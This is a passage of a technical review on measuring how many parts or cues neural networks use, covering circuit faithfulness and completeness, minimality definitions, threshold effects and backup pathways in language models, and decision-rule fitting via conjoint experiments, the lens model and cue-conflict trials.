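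A standard task is indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom left, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". The output to explain is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The search for a circuit then has four steps:

1. Choose what to count. Nodes can be whole heads and MLPs or single neurons, and edges are the connections between nodes.
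2. Score each node or edge by how much the output changes when it takes its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the names swapped. Testing them separately is slow, so most programs estimate all the effects at once from gradients, often with a version of integrated gradients.
3. Keep the k with the highest scores and ablate the others. The replacement can be zero, an average over a dataset, or the value from the corrupted prompt.
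4. Measure how much of the behaviour remains, and repeat for other values of k.

Step 4 uses two measures, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define as follows:

Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the average output over the test inputs. M is the intact model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, M∖C is the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the average output is 4 for the intact model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 without the circuit. Then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name.

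Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness tests whether the behaviour survives without it, much as insertion and deletion curves do for inputs. Suppose two heads can each produce the full answer alone. Either one has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because ablating it leaves the other to produce the answer. A researcher who reported only faithfulness would count one head and miss the other.

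Faithfulness looks like a percentage but can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, describe a multiple-choice question for which the output is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. It was −0.04 for the intact model, −0.16 on the corrupted question and 0.10 for a circuit of 5,000 edges. The circuit's faithfulness is therefore about 2.2, because it did better than the model it should reproduce. Wu and Barez propose a bounded measure instead:

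1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(corrupted)|, 1)

This penalises overshooting as much as falling short, and gives the same circuit a score of 0.

### Four kinds of minimality

A circuit's size is not very informative unless the search has removed the parts that the behaviour doesn't need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four standards for this and illustrates them with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. Part 1 computes x₂, parts 2 and 3 both compute x₁, parts 4 and 5 both compute x₁ ⊕ x₂, and part 6 always computes 0. Here ⊕ means exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six parts with ⊕, and since equal values cancel, its output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if its parts combine to x₂ on every input.

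| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

The full six-part network is quasi-minimal because it fails without part 1, even though part 6 does nothing. In the circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3, removing only part 2 or only part 3 leaves x₁ uncancelled, but removing both leaves part 1, which is faithful by itself. Parts 2 and 4 form a subset-minimal circuit because they combine to x₂ and neither is faithful alone. A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest parts possible, which here is one. Circuits for the same function can therefore have six, three, two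 or one parts, depending on which of the four standards is used.

For input cues, one pass that tries to free each cue gives a subset-minimal result, because fixing extra cues can never break a guarantee. Circuits don't always have this property. For example, a circuit containing only part 1 is faithful, but adding part 2 makes it unfaithful. Repeating the passes until no single part can be removed guarantees only a locally minimal circuit, and the number of tests grows with the square of the number of parts. A binary search needs far fewer tests but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

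Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds again under a stricter test. The circuit must match the model on every input in a given range, whatever values the ablated parts take as the input varies over a range at least as wide. If the test also allows any mixture of those values, one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit.

The stricter test also gives a lower limit on the minimum circuit size. If ablating a group of parts breaks the full model, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from that group, by the same argument that applies to certificates and blocks of input cues. Listing many small groups of this kind gives the limit, because a faithful circuit must include a part from each. In some experiments, the one-pass circuit matched this limit, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

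These tests require a verifier, so the experiments used small image networks. The table shows average circuit sizes for three ways of replacing the ablated parts. The figure in brackets is the share of circuits that stayed within the permitted error for every replacement in the range.

| Images and unit | Zeros | Averages | Every value in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neurons | 20.0 (58%) | 19.2 (56%) | 17.0 (100%) |
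| CIFAR-10, filters | 65.1 (46%) | 64.1 (33%) | 65.6 (100%) |
| GTSRB, filters | 32.6 (38%) | 33.4 (41%) | 34.3 (100%) |

Circuits with a guarantee were close in size to those from the usual methods, and on MNIST they were the smallest. This is likely because zero can lie far outside the values a neuron takes on inputs in the range, so setting a neuron to zero disturbs the network more than any value the verifier has to cover. About half of the circuits from the usual methods failed when the replacement value changed. Finding each guaranteed circuit took about 12 minutes on MNIST and 90 minutes on CIFAR-10, while the usual methods took a fraction of a second.

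### Why internal parts are not cues

The size of a circuit, even a cardinally minimal one, is the number of network parts in it, which has no fixed relation to the number of cues. A network with a single neuron can use 784 cues by adding up all the pixels of an image. Another network can use 200 neurons for one cue by copying a single pixel into each neuron and averaging them.

Trained networks show the same mismatch between the number of cues and the size of the circuit. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Their test sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which the model should continue with "are" and "is". The choice of verb therefore depends on one cue, but the circuit responsible for it had about 200 neurons.

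Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero, then traced how they perform simple tasks. In one task, the model closes a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end, so the answer depends on one token. A tiny circuit can also combine a great many cues.

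In another task, the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. This circuit is smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it uses the whole context. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Every token affects the result, because a token that isn't a bracket lowers the average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while two among 50 give 0.04. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that long lists would mislead the model. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

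A single neuron can also mix internal features. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small language model whose neurons mostly respond to one recognisable concept each, then trained a denser layer to imitate one of its layers. Each neuron in the denser layer combined about 150 of the original neurons, so counting it as one unit hides that mixture.

### Neurons, outputs and edges

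The choice of internal unit can change the count as much as the choice between pixels and patches does for images. An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then combines them into an output vector that it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of these activations with circuits made of the output vector's coordinates. When they scored units with integrated gradients, the activation circuits were about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness and completeness.

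The researchers suggest this is because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which encourages the network to give separate neurons separate roles. Nothing encourages it to do the same for the output coordinates. The mixing step spreads one neuron's contribution over thousands of coordinates, so a circuit may need many coordinates to carry what one neuron carries.

Circuit size also depended on the scoring method. The figure of about 200 neurons comes from RelP, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it computes the gradient. RelP ranked the neurons better than integrated gradients did, so fewer of them were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. It also needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten.

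Counting edges gives a much larger number for the same task. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. An investigator could therefore report the size of this model's subject-verb agreement circuit as 200 neurons or as 100,000 edges.

Circuit size also depends on how nodes are counted across token positions. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes, while Gao and colleagues keep or delete a node at all positions together. A neuron that matters at five positions counts as five nodes under the first rule and one under the second.

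### The faithfulness threshold

Faithfulness usually rises gradually as the circuit grows, so the size also depends on how much faithfulness the investigator requires. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows that this choice can change which of two networks has the smaller circuit.

Elimadi started from one copy of GPT-2 Small and trained it further in two ways on the same billion tokens. The standard version received ordinary training. The robust version also received adversarial training, which altered the numerical codes of the words. Both versions then identified the indirect object correctly in more than 99% of prompts. Elimadi ranked the edges with integrated gradients and measured faithfulness at a fixed series of circuit sizes.

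| Edges kept | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a faithfulness threshold of 70%, the standard model needs 512 edges and the robust model needs 1,000. Both need 1,000 at 85%. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 and the robust model still needs 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as a partial subgraph rather than a circuit, and concludes that the robust model has the smaller circuit when high faithfulness is required. Three other robust models that passed the study's checks showed the same advantage over the standard model at 90% and 95%, as did the robust model in another pair trained on different text.

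The direction of the result therefore looks reliable, but the size of the gap does not. With 1,000 edges, the two models differ by only four percentage points. The standard model's curve is so flat beyond this point that a small difference in faithfulness corresponds to a large difference in edges. A threshold of 88% would give 2,000 edges against 1,000, a ratio of two instead of four. The sizes tested are also far apart, so the actual number reported as 4,000 could be anywhere between 2,000 and 4,000.

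The robust model's curve also falls from 0.97 to 0.92 before rising. If the circuit has to stay above 95% as more edges are restored, the robust model needs 8,000 edges, and its advantage at that threshold shrinks from eightfold to twofold. Adding edges can reduce faithfulness because some of them push the output away from the right answer, and the ranking ignores the sign of the scores. The smallest circuits did worse than the fully corrupted model.

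Elimadi also counted features at one layer, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Accounting for 90% of the total attribution took 343 features in the standard model and 276 in the robust one. This agrees with the earlier finding that adversarial training makes attribution scores on images more concentrated. But the robust model also had fewer active features (1,196 against 1,612), so the features needed were a slightly larger share of the active ones (23% against 21%). Neither the count nor the share predicts the number of edges, which was larger, equal or smaller for the robust model depending on the threshold.

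### One question or a whole task

Researchers usually average edge scores over hundreds of similar prompts to get one circuit for the task. Wu and Barez instead looked for the circuit behind a single answer. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with 386,713 edges, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects.

The standard method needed about 200,000 edges, or 51.7% of the total, to score 0.6 on the bounded measure. On astronomy questions, it needed about 100,000 edges to do better than a random choice of edges. The researchers suspected that scores from a single question were too noisy to rank the edges well. They had another language model write nine paraphrases of each question, scored the edges separately for each version, built ten circuits, and kept the one that best reproduced the answer to the original question. With this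 procedure, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, scored 0.6 on average.

Most of the original count was therefore due to a poor ranking, as with the ablation curves for pixels, and the smaller number is still only an upper limit. Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question that scores them also favours circuits that score well by chance. Wu and Barez checked for this on one indirect-object prompt. The circuits from its different wordings had 500 edges each, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. This suggests a common core, but most of each circuit changed with the wording.

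A circuit for a whole task has the opposite problem, because it can combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, in one dataset. In the entity-binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name what a given box contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit from the mixed dataset was no larger, but its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

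That circuit was mostly a union of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism, and its size may be the combined size of two smaller mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then asked whether the same thing happens within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, using, for example, active or passive sentences, or two or three people. They found a separate circuit for each variant, and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models to see whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other.

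| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 |
| Only one transfers | 86 |
| Neither transfers | 7 |

One of the largest drops in faithfulness was on the box questions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism contains the other, so the 86 pairs that transferred only one way are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the 7 in which neither circuit transferred. The overlap between circuits partly matched these results. The median share of common edges was lowest, at 0.45, for pairs in which neither circuit transferred, but was about the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and both ways (0.54). For the box questions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, overlap and transfer were both weaker for objects further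 apart in the list.

As with the address function, a model may use a small circuit for each answer but a large one for the whole task, so a circuit size is only meaningful together with the set of prompts it covers.

### Many weak heads

The methods above assume that the important parts stand out when an investigator tests them one at a time. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a behaviour for which this assumption fails. Their prompts list up to twelve short sentences, each followed by a made-up label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The model then has to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

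In Qwen3-4B, the model they examined most closely, three large groups of heads do most of the work:

- About twenty writer heads copy the class of each example sentence, such as complaint or compliment, to the label after it.
- About ninety reader heads compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels that match.
- About two dozen brake heads push against the label that appeared most recently, which offsets the readers' bias towards recent examples.

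One cue can pass through many parts of a network. In each example, the components that write to the residual stream carry a single fact with two possible values, which takes up only one direction in the stream. No single component accounts for more than 5% of the effect of changing that fact, and the top twenty together account for 64% to 92%.

Gao and Gao tested the readers and brakes by replacing heads' outputs with averages, first one head at a time and then in groups. They chose the groups on one set of prompts and tested them on others. The table shows the change in margin (in nats), with the result for a random group of the same size in brackets.

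| Heads ablated | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| The one whose loss lowers the margin most | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| The one whose loss raises it most | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| 20 readers | −0.74 (+0.02) | −0.56 (0.00) |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 (+0.22) | +1.90 (+0.12) |

In Llama, 271 of the 288 heads tested changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats when ablated alone. A search for individually necessary heads would find none. But ablating 24 of them together raised the margin by 1.90 nats (95% interval 1.12 to 2.67). These heads oppose the answer, so a circuit made only of parts that support it would leave them out, even though they change the output more than the readers do.

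Gao and Gao attribute the large groups to the limited strength of each head. In Qwen, no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When the new sentence changes class, 14 heads produce half of the direct change in the output and 46 produce 80%.

Limited strength is only part of the explanation. Doubling the output of three strong readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats, as expected if the readers' effects add up. Ablating the other seventeen lowered it by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered only about half of that loss. The seventeen must therefore carry information that the three do not. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the work this way.

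Other steps of the same computation are concentrated in a few heads. In Qwen, two heads account for 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. The number of heads involved thus varies greatly between steps that carry equally simple facts.

#### How the reference value changed the test

Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough on their own. They kept those heads' outputs at the last token, where the model gives its answer, and replaced the outputs of all other heads at that token. The model ran as usual at all other positions, so the test covers how it reads the stored classes but not how it writes them.

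The result depended on the reference value that replaced each ablated head's output. Averages over ordinary text were so far from the heads' normal outputs in these prompts that the later layers stopped working properly, and the test could not separate good circuits from bad ones. For one type of label, keeping only the named heads reduced the margin from +1.13 to −0.79 nats, which alone would suggest that they were far from sufficient, but keeping a random set of the same size gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82.

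With reference values from similar prompts, the test distinguished the circuit from a random set of heads. The circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin, while the random set did about as badly as keeping no heads.

The researchers report an error in their first attempt to find similar prompts. Their dataset stores each set of example sentences several times in a row with different labels, and the program took replacement values for the ablated heads from the next prompt in the list. For made-up labels, this was the same prompt with another pair of labels, so the replacements still contained information about the right answer. With this error, the 79 heads seemed to outperform the intact model by 0.49 nats. After the correction, they fell short of it by 0.28 nats. In a related test with real words as labels, the next prompt had the labels swapped, so the same mistake put evidence for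 the wrong answer into the ablated heads.

A later search with real words as labels added 110 heads. Most of these barely matter when the labels are made up, so the circuit's size again depends on the prompts. With all 189 heads, the circuit did better than the intact model on made-up labels too. On one type of made-up label, its margin was 0.89 nats above the intact model's 0.55, because many of the heads left out lower the margin. The circuit's faithfulness is about 2.3 if the margin with no heads is the baseline, but 0 on the bounded measure from Wu and Barez. The circuit is therefore more than sufficient if the investigator wants to preserve the answer, but it fails completely if the aim is to preserve the exact margin.

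### Backup pathways

Ablating a component can also change what other components do. Elimadi reviews earlier studies of self-repair, in which later components make up for some of the loss after researchers ablate an earlier one. Self-repair occurs in language models of different families and sizes, and it has several causes.

Ablating a head can lower the output by less than the head contributed. One cause is other heads that suppress whatever the model is copying. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to the score of a name, and a second head subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, for a net effect of 0.6. Ablating the first head also leaves the second with nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 0.6. Another cause is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and can make the remaining contributions larger when one is removed.

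Testing parts one at a time tends to understate how many parts a behaviour uses. In two layers of Qwen, Gao and Gao ablated all the heads they had not yet named. For one type of label, this lowered the margin by 0.36 nats, whereas ablating the same heads one at a time lowered it by a total of only 0.01 nats. Some heads had seemed harmful when tested alone, but removing them no longer helped once the others were gone.

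An investigator can look for backups by ablating one part and then scoring the others again. A part that becomes more important in the second round is a backup for the ablated one. Elimadi applied this test to whole heads and MLPs and found that backups did not explain why the standard model did better among small partial circuits. But the test covered only 10 to 14 nodes, and neither model was close to full faithfulness at that size, so it doesn't show whether backups contribute to the large gap in edges at 90% and 95% faithfulness.

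Because of backups, a search that stops once it reaches high faithfulness may return only one of several interchangeable pathways, so investigators should report a circuit's completeness along with its size.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues show that two networks can do a task equally well with circuits of very different sizes, so circuit size does not measure the cues that the task requires. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted Python code equally well, using 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they trained a mask to switch off as many nodes as possible while keeping the error below a target.

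At equal error, the sparse model's circuits had on average about 16 times fewer edges. The networks had the same tasks and the same information in their prompts, so the difference comes from how they organise the computation. The circuits were also necessary for their tasks. Ablating only the few nodes in a circuit severely harmed performance, so the rest of the network could not adequately compensate.

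Setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its circuits smaller, but with the total number of weights fixed, it also makes the model worse at predicting code. Larger models reduce this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Each of the five MLPs in their model has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active for any token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons retained 95% of this probability on its own, and ablating only those neurons left 20% of it. For 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, although for one prompt a circuit of 50 neurons was not enough to retain 95%.

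The design keeps these counts low. The researchers ablated neurons by setting them to zero, which changes nothing for a neuron that is already inactive, so a circuit can never need more than 40 neurons per token. Their measure of faithfulness is also more lenient than the usual one, because it divides the probability the circuit gives the right word by the full model's without subtracting a baseline. If a fully ablated model still gave the right word half of its normal probability, an empty circuit would score 0.5. The circuits contain only MLP neurons, and the attention heads that bring in information from earlier words are left intact and not counted. A prediction with a circuit of 12 neurons can therefore depend on any number of words in the prompt.

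## Varying the cues independently and fitting a decision rule

A researcher can also fit a rule to a network's answers, rather than study the circuits that compute them. The researcher creates many options whose attributes vary independently, records which ones the network chooses, and estimates each attribute's weight. Psychologists call this policy capturing. The version with randomly combined attributes is a conjoint or discrete choice experiment. Every option has a value for every attribute, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a replacement for a missing cue. The fitted rule describes the network's policy over many inputs instead of one decision.

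### Designing the choices

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, ran such an experiment on two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each of 10,000 questions described two invented applicants for immigration to the United States and asked which one to admit. A program randomly set the values of nine attributes for each applicant, including education, English, profession, work plans and earlier trips to the country.

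Combining cue values at random makes it possible to separate the effects of income and rent, which always move together in the lender's records. However, some of the invented cases are implausible.

The researcher also has to decide how much to vary each cue. If prices differ by 1% and quality differs a great deal, price will hardly affect the choices, even if the network would respond strongly to a larger price difference. An estimated weight therefore depends on the range of values tested as well as on the cue.

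### Estimating the weights and comparing rules

Mao and Zhao used a logit model, the standard choice for such data. With two options, it is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where P(A) is the probability of choosing option A, xᵢ is A's value on cue i minus B's, and wᵢ is the weight of that cue. An attribute with several categories, such as profession, gets one weight for each category relative to a reference category.

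*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar model, with the cumulative normal distribution in place of the logit curve. It expresses three rules in the same form, and they differ only in the score s and a constant for noise.

| Rule | Score s | Weights to estimate, with n cues |
|---|---|---|
| One cue | w × x for the most predictive cue | 1 |
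| Equal weights | w × the sum of all x | 1 |
| Weighted sum | Σ wᵢxᵢ | n |

The weighted sum includes the other two rules as special cases, so it can always fit the choices used for estimation at least as well as they do. For a fair comparison, the researcher therefore estimates the weights on, say, 80% of the choices and calculates how probable the held-out 20% are under each rule. If the network uses only one cue, the extra weights have only fitted chance patterns in the first 80%, and they don't help predict the rest.

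Two features of networks complicate the fitting. Many networks always give the same answer to the same question, so the noise term in the fitted model represents the rule's errors. If a weighted sum predicts every choice correctly, the estimated weights grow without limit unless the fitting procedure penalises large weights. A network may also use one cue on some inputs and several on others. Binz and colleagues describe a reanalysis of human choices in which a mixture of take-the-best and a weighted sum fitted better than either rule alone.

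### The lens model

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced, compares how a judge uses cues with how the same cues relate to the truth. It needs two regressions on one set of cues, one that predicts the truth and one that predicts the judgements. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applies it to language models and gives the equation that connects the two:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

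- rₐ, the achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- Rₑ, the environmental predictability, is the correlation between the truth and its prediction from the cues.
- Rₛ, the consistency, is the correlation between the judgements and their prediction from the cues.
- G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the judgements that the regressions leave unexplained.

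For example, if Rₑ is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.9, G is 0.5 and C is 0, the achievement is 0.36. The judge is consistent and the cues are informative, but the judge weights them badly.

The first step in counting cues is to check Rₛ. If it is low, the fitted weights describe only a small part of the policy, so the number of large weights means little. Rₛ may be low because the policy uses a cue that isn't on the list or because the cues interact. For example, a policy might answer yes when exactly one of two yes-or-no cues is present. If the cues vary independently, the regression gives both a weight of zero, although changing either one always reverses the answer.

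When cues are correlated, the matching index G can be close to 1 even if a policy ignores most of them, so G does not measure how many cues the policy uses. This is another reason to vary the cues independently. Suppose the truth depends equally on three standardised cues and a policy uses only the first. G is 1/√3, or 0.58, if the cues are independent, but 0.97 if each pair of cues has a correlation of 0.9.

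### Choices that cannot separate the rules

Collecting more choices does not help identify a decision rule if the candidate rules would all produce the same choices. For example, when cues are yes-or-no and weights are noncompensatory, meaning each is larger than the sum of all later ones, a weighted sum always makes the same choice as take-the-best.

The condition is also necessary. If some weight is smaller than the sum of the later ones, the researcher can build options A and B that tie on all earlier cues, with that weight's cue favouring A and every later cue favouring B. Take-the-best then picks A and the weighted sum picks B. When the condition holds, no such pair exists and the two rules always make the same choice, so only examining the network's internal computation could show which one it carries out.

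With real-valued cues, the weighted sum and the one-cue rule no longer always agree. With weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛, suppose A is ahead by 0.1 on the first cue and behind by 0.5 on each of the others. The first cue adds 0.05 for A and the others add about 0.19 for B, so the weighted sum favors B while the first cue alone favors A. Binz and colleagues calculate that reducing each of their cues to two values would require over four times as many trials to tell an ideal weighted sum from a one-cue rule.

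The rules also agree whenever one option is better on every cue. A weaker condition, called cumulative dominance, is enough. It holds when the cues are ordered from most to least important and option A's running total of cue values is higher than option B's at every step. Take-the-best, tallying and any weighted sum with positive weights in that order then all choose A. Suppose A has the first two of three cues and B has only the third. The running totals are 1, 2 and 2 for A, and 0, 0 and 1 for B. All the rules choose A because B's one advantage can't outweigh A's advantage on a more important cue.

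Binz and colleagues cite work showing that noncompensatory weights and cumulative dominance are both fairly common in real decision problems. Everyday records may therefore contain few choices on which the rules disagree, so a good fit for one rule is weak evidence against the others.

Different decision rules can be hard to tell apart even when the attributes are randomised. For example, a network might choose between two options by a weighted sum of three yes-or-no cues, with weights of 5, 4 and 3, where each cue is equally likely to be present or absent in either option. This rule is compensatory, but it differs from take-the-best only when the first cue favours one option and both of the others favour its rival, which has a probability of ½ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 32. Take-the-best would therefore reproduce about 97% of the choices even though it is the wrong rule.

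### Cue-conflict trials

The solution is to include many trials in which the strongest cue opposes several weaker ones. The table shows the choice under each of three rules when four cues have weights of 6, 4, 3 and 1. The options tie on any cue not listed.

| Cues for A | Cues for B | Take-the-best | Weighted sum | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | A | A (14 to 0) | A |
| 1, 2 | 3 | A | A (10 to 3) | A |
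| 1 | 2, 4 | A | A (6 to 5) | B |
| 1 | 2, 3 | A | B (6 to 7) | B |

The first two rows cannot distinguish between the rules. The third row identifies tallying, and the fourth identifies take-the-best. The hardest test for a one-cue policy sets every other cue against the first, with differences as large as the design allows. If the decision still follows the first cue, and the cues don't interact, no combination of the others within that range can outweigh it.

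Conflict trials can therefore reveal compensation, which a search for sufficient subsets with neutral masking cannot detect.

One pair of applicants in the immigration study was a natural conflict trial. Neither applicant planned to work, and both wanted to join relatives. The first spoke through an interpreter but had previously entered the country on a tourist visa. The second spoke fluent English and had more work experience, but had once entered without permission. GPT-3.5 picked the second applicant and GPT-4 picked the first. In the main experiment, GPT-4 also rejected almost all applicants with an unauthorised entry, which is consistent with few other cues outweighing that one. However, a single pair is weak evidence, and the first applicant also had more schooling.

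Large average effects can't replace such trials. Mao and Zhao found that plans for work were the most important attribute for both models. With the other attributes held constant, having a contract with an employer rather than intending to look for work raised the probability of admission by about 97.5 percentage points for GPT-4 and 82.8 for GPT-3.5. When nothing opposes a cue, even a small weight can settle the choice, so these figures don't show whether the other eight attributes could together outweigh a contract.

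#### An early experiment with images

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, applied the same idea to small image classifiers. Their images were 30 by 30 pixels and fell into three classes. Each image contained two cues, either of which was enough to identify the class. One was a group of dots, which were spread evenly or gathered in the centre or the corner. The other was a set of three symbols, each a "+" or an "x", whose mixture encoded the class.

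They trained one network on images in which the two cues always agreed, and another on images in which the symbols were always right but the scatter pointed to the wrong class 23% of the time. The table shows accuracy on four kinds of test images for networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons.

| Training images | Both cues | Scatter only | Symbols only | Scatter wrong in 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
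| Cues always agree | 97.5% | 96.2% | 33.3% | 75.6% |
| Scatter wrong in 23% | 96.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 87.1% |

The first network did no better than chance on the symbols. The last column includes the conflict trials. The first network's accuracy there was close to 77%, the share of images in which the scatter was right, so it must have followed the scatter in nearly every conflict. If the second network was as accurate as usual on the images without a conflict, it followed the symbols in a little over half of the images with one.

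The first network could have learned the symbols, since a network trained on symbols alone reached 100% accuracy. But that took about 849 passes through the training data, compared with 95 for the scatter alone. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that when both cues are equally informative, training settles on the one the network can learn faster. Both networks in the table had the same architecture and task, so changing the reliability of one cue was enough to turn a one-cue policy into a two-cue policy.

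### Networks that learn which cues to use

Binz and colleagues trained networks on thousands of choice tasks to find out when simple rules emerge. In each task, the network chose repeatedly between two options with real-valued cues. A hidden set of weights determined which option was better, and the network was told the right answer after every choice. The weights changed from task to task, so the network had to learn to infer them from feedback.

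This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. After training, the network's connections stay fixed, and it adapts to a new task only through its internal activity. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain that this training pushes a network towards the statistically best inferences for the kind of tasks it was trained on, although no theorem guarantees that it reaches them.

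The 2022 study added a limit on the network's description length, the number of bits needed to specify its connections. The resulting strategy depended on what information the tasks provided about the cues in advance.

| Known in advance | Strategy the network learned |
|---|---|
| The order of importance | One cue |
| The direction in which each cue counts | Equal weights |
| Neither | A weighted sum |

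Both simple strategies reduce how much the network has to learn. When the order of the cues is known, it only has to learn how to use the top cue. When their directions are known, it can add up the cues without learning separate weights. In three experiments, most people also used the simple rule that suited what they knew.

The limit on description length contributed to the one-cue result. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) compares the limited network with an unlimited version trained under the conditions that favour one cue. The unlimited version spread its weights more evenly and chose more accurately, but its computation was more complex.

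#### How concentrated the weights were

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, repeated the simulation with a model they call ERMI. They had a language model write about 7,000 realistic tasks for each of the three conditions, and trained transformers on them with no limit on description length. They tested the transformers on the 2022 tasks with four cues, and calculated the Gini index of the weights at the tenth choice. The last column below gives the effective number of cues, n(1 − Gini).

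| Known in advance | Gini index (standard error) | Effective number of cues |
|---|---|---|
| The order of importance | 0.34 (0.06) | 2.6 |
| The directions | 0.07 (0.01) | 3.7 |
| Neither | 0.18 (0.03) | 3.3 |

The order of the three values agrees with the 2022 result, but the first value, 0.34, is too low to support Jagadish and colleagues' description of it as a one-reason strategy. With four cues, a policy that uses only one has a Gini index of 0.75, more than twice as high. The value is also barely above the index of the true weights, which the 2022 tasks draw from a normal distribution. The absolute values of four such weights have an average Gini index of about 0.3.

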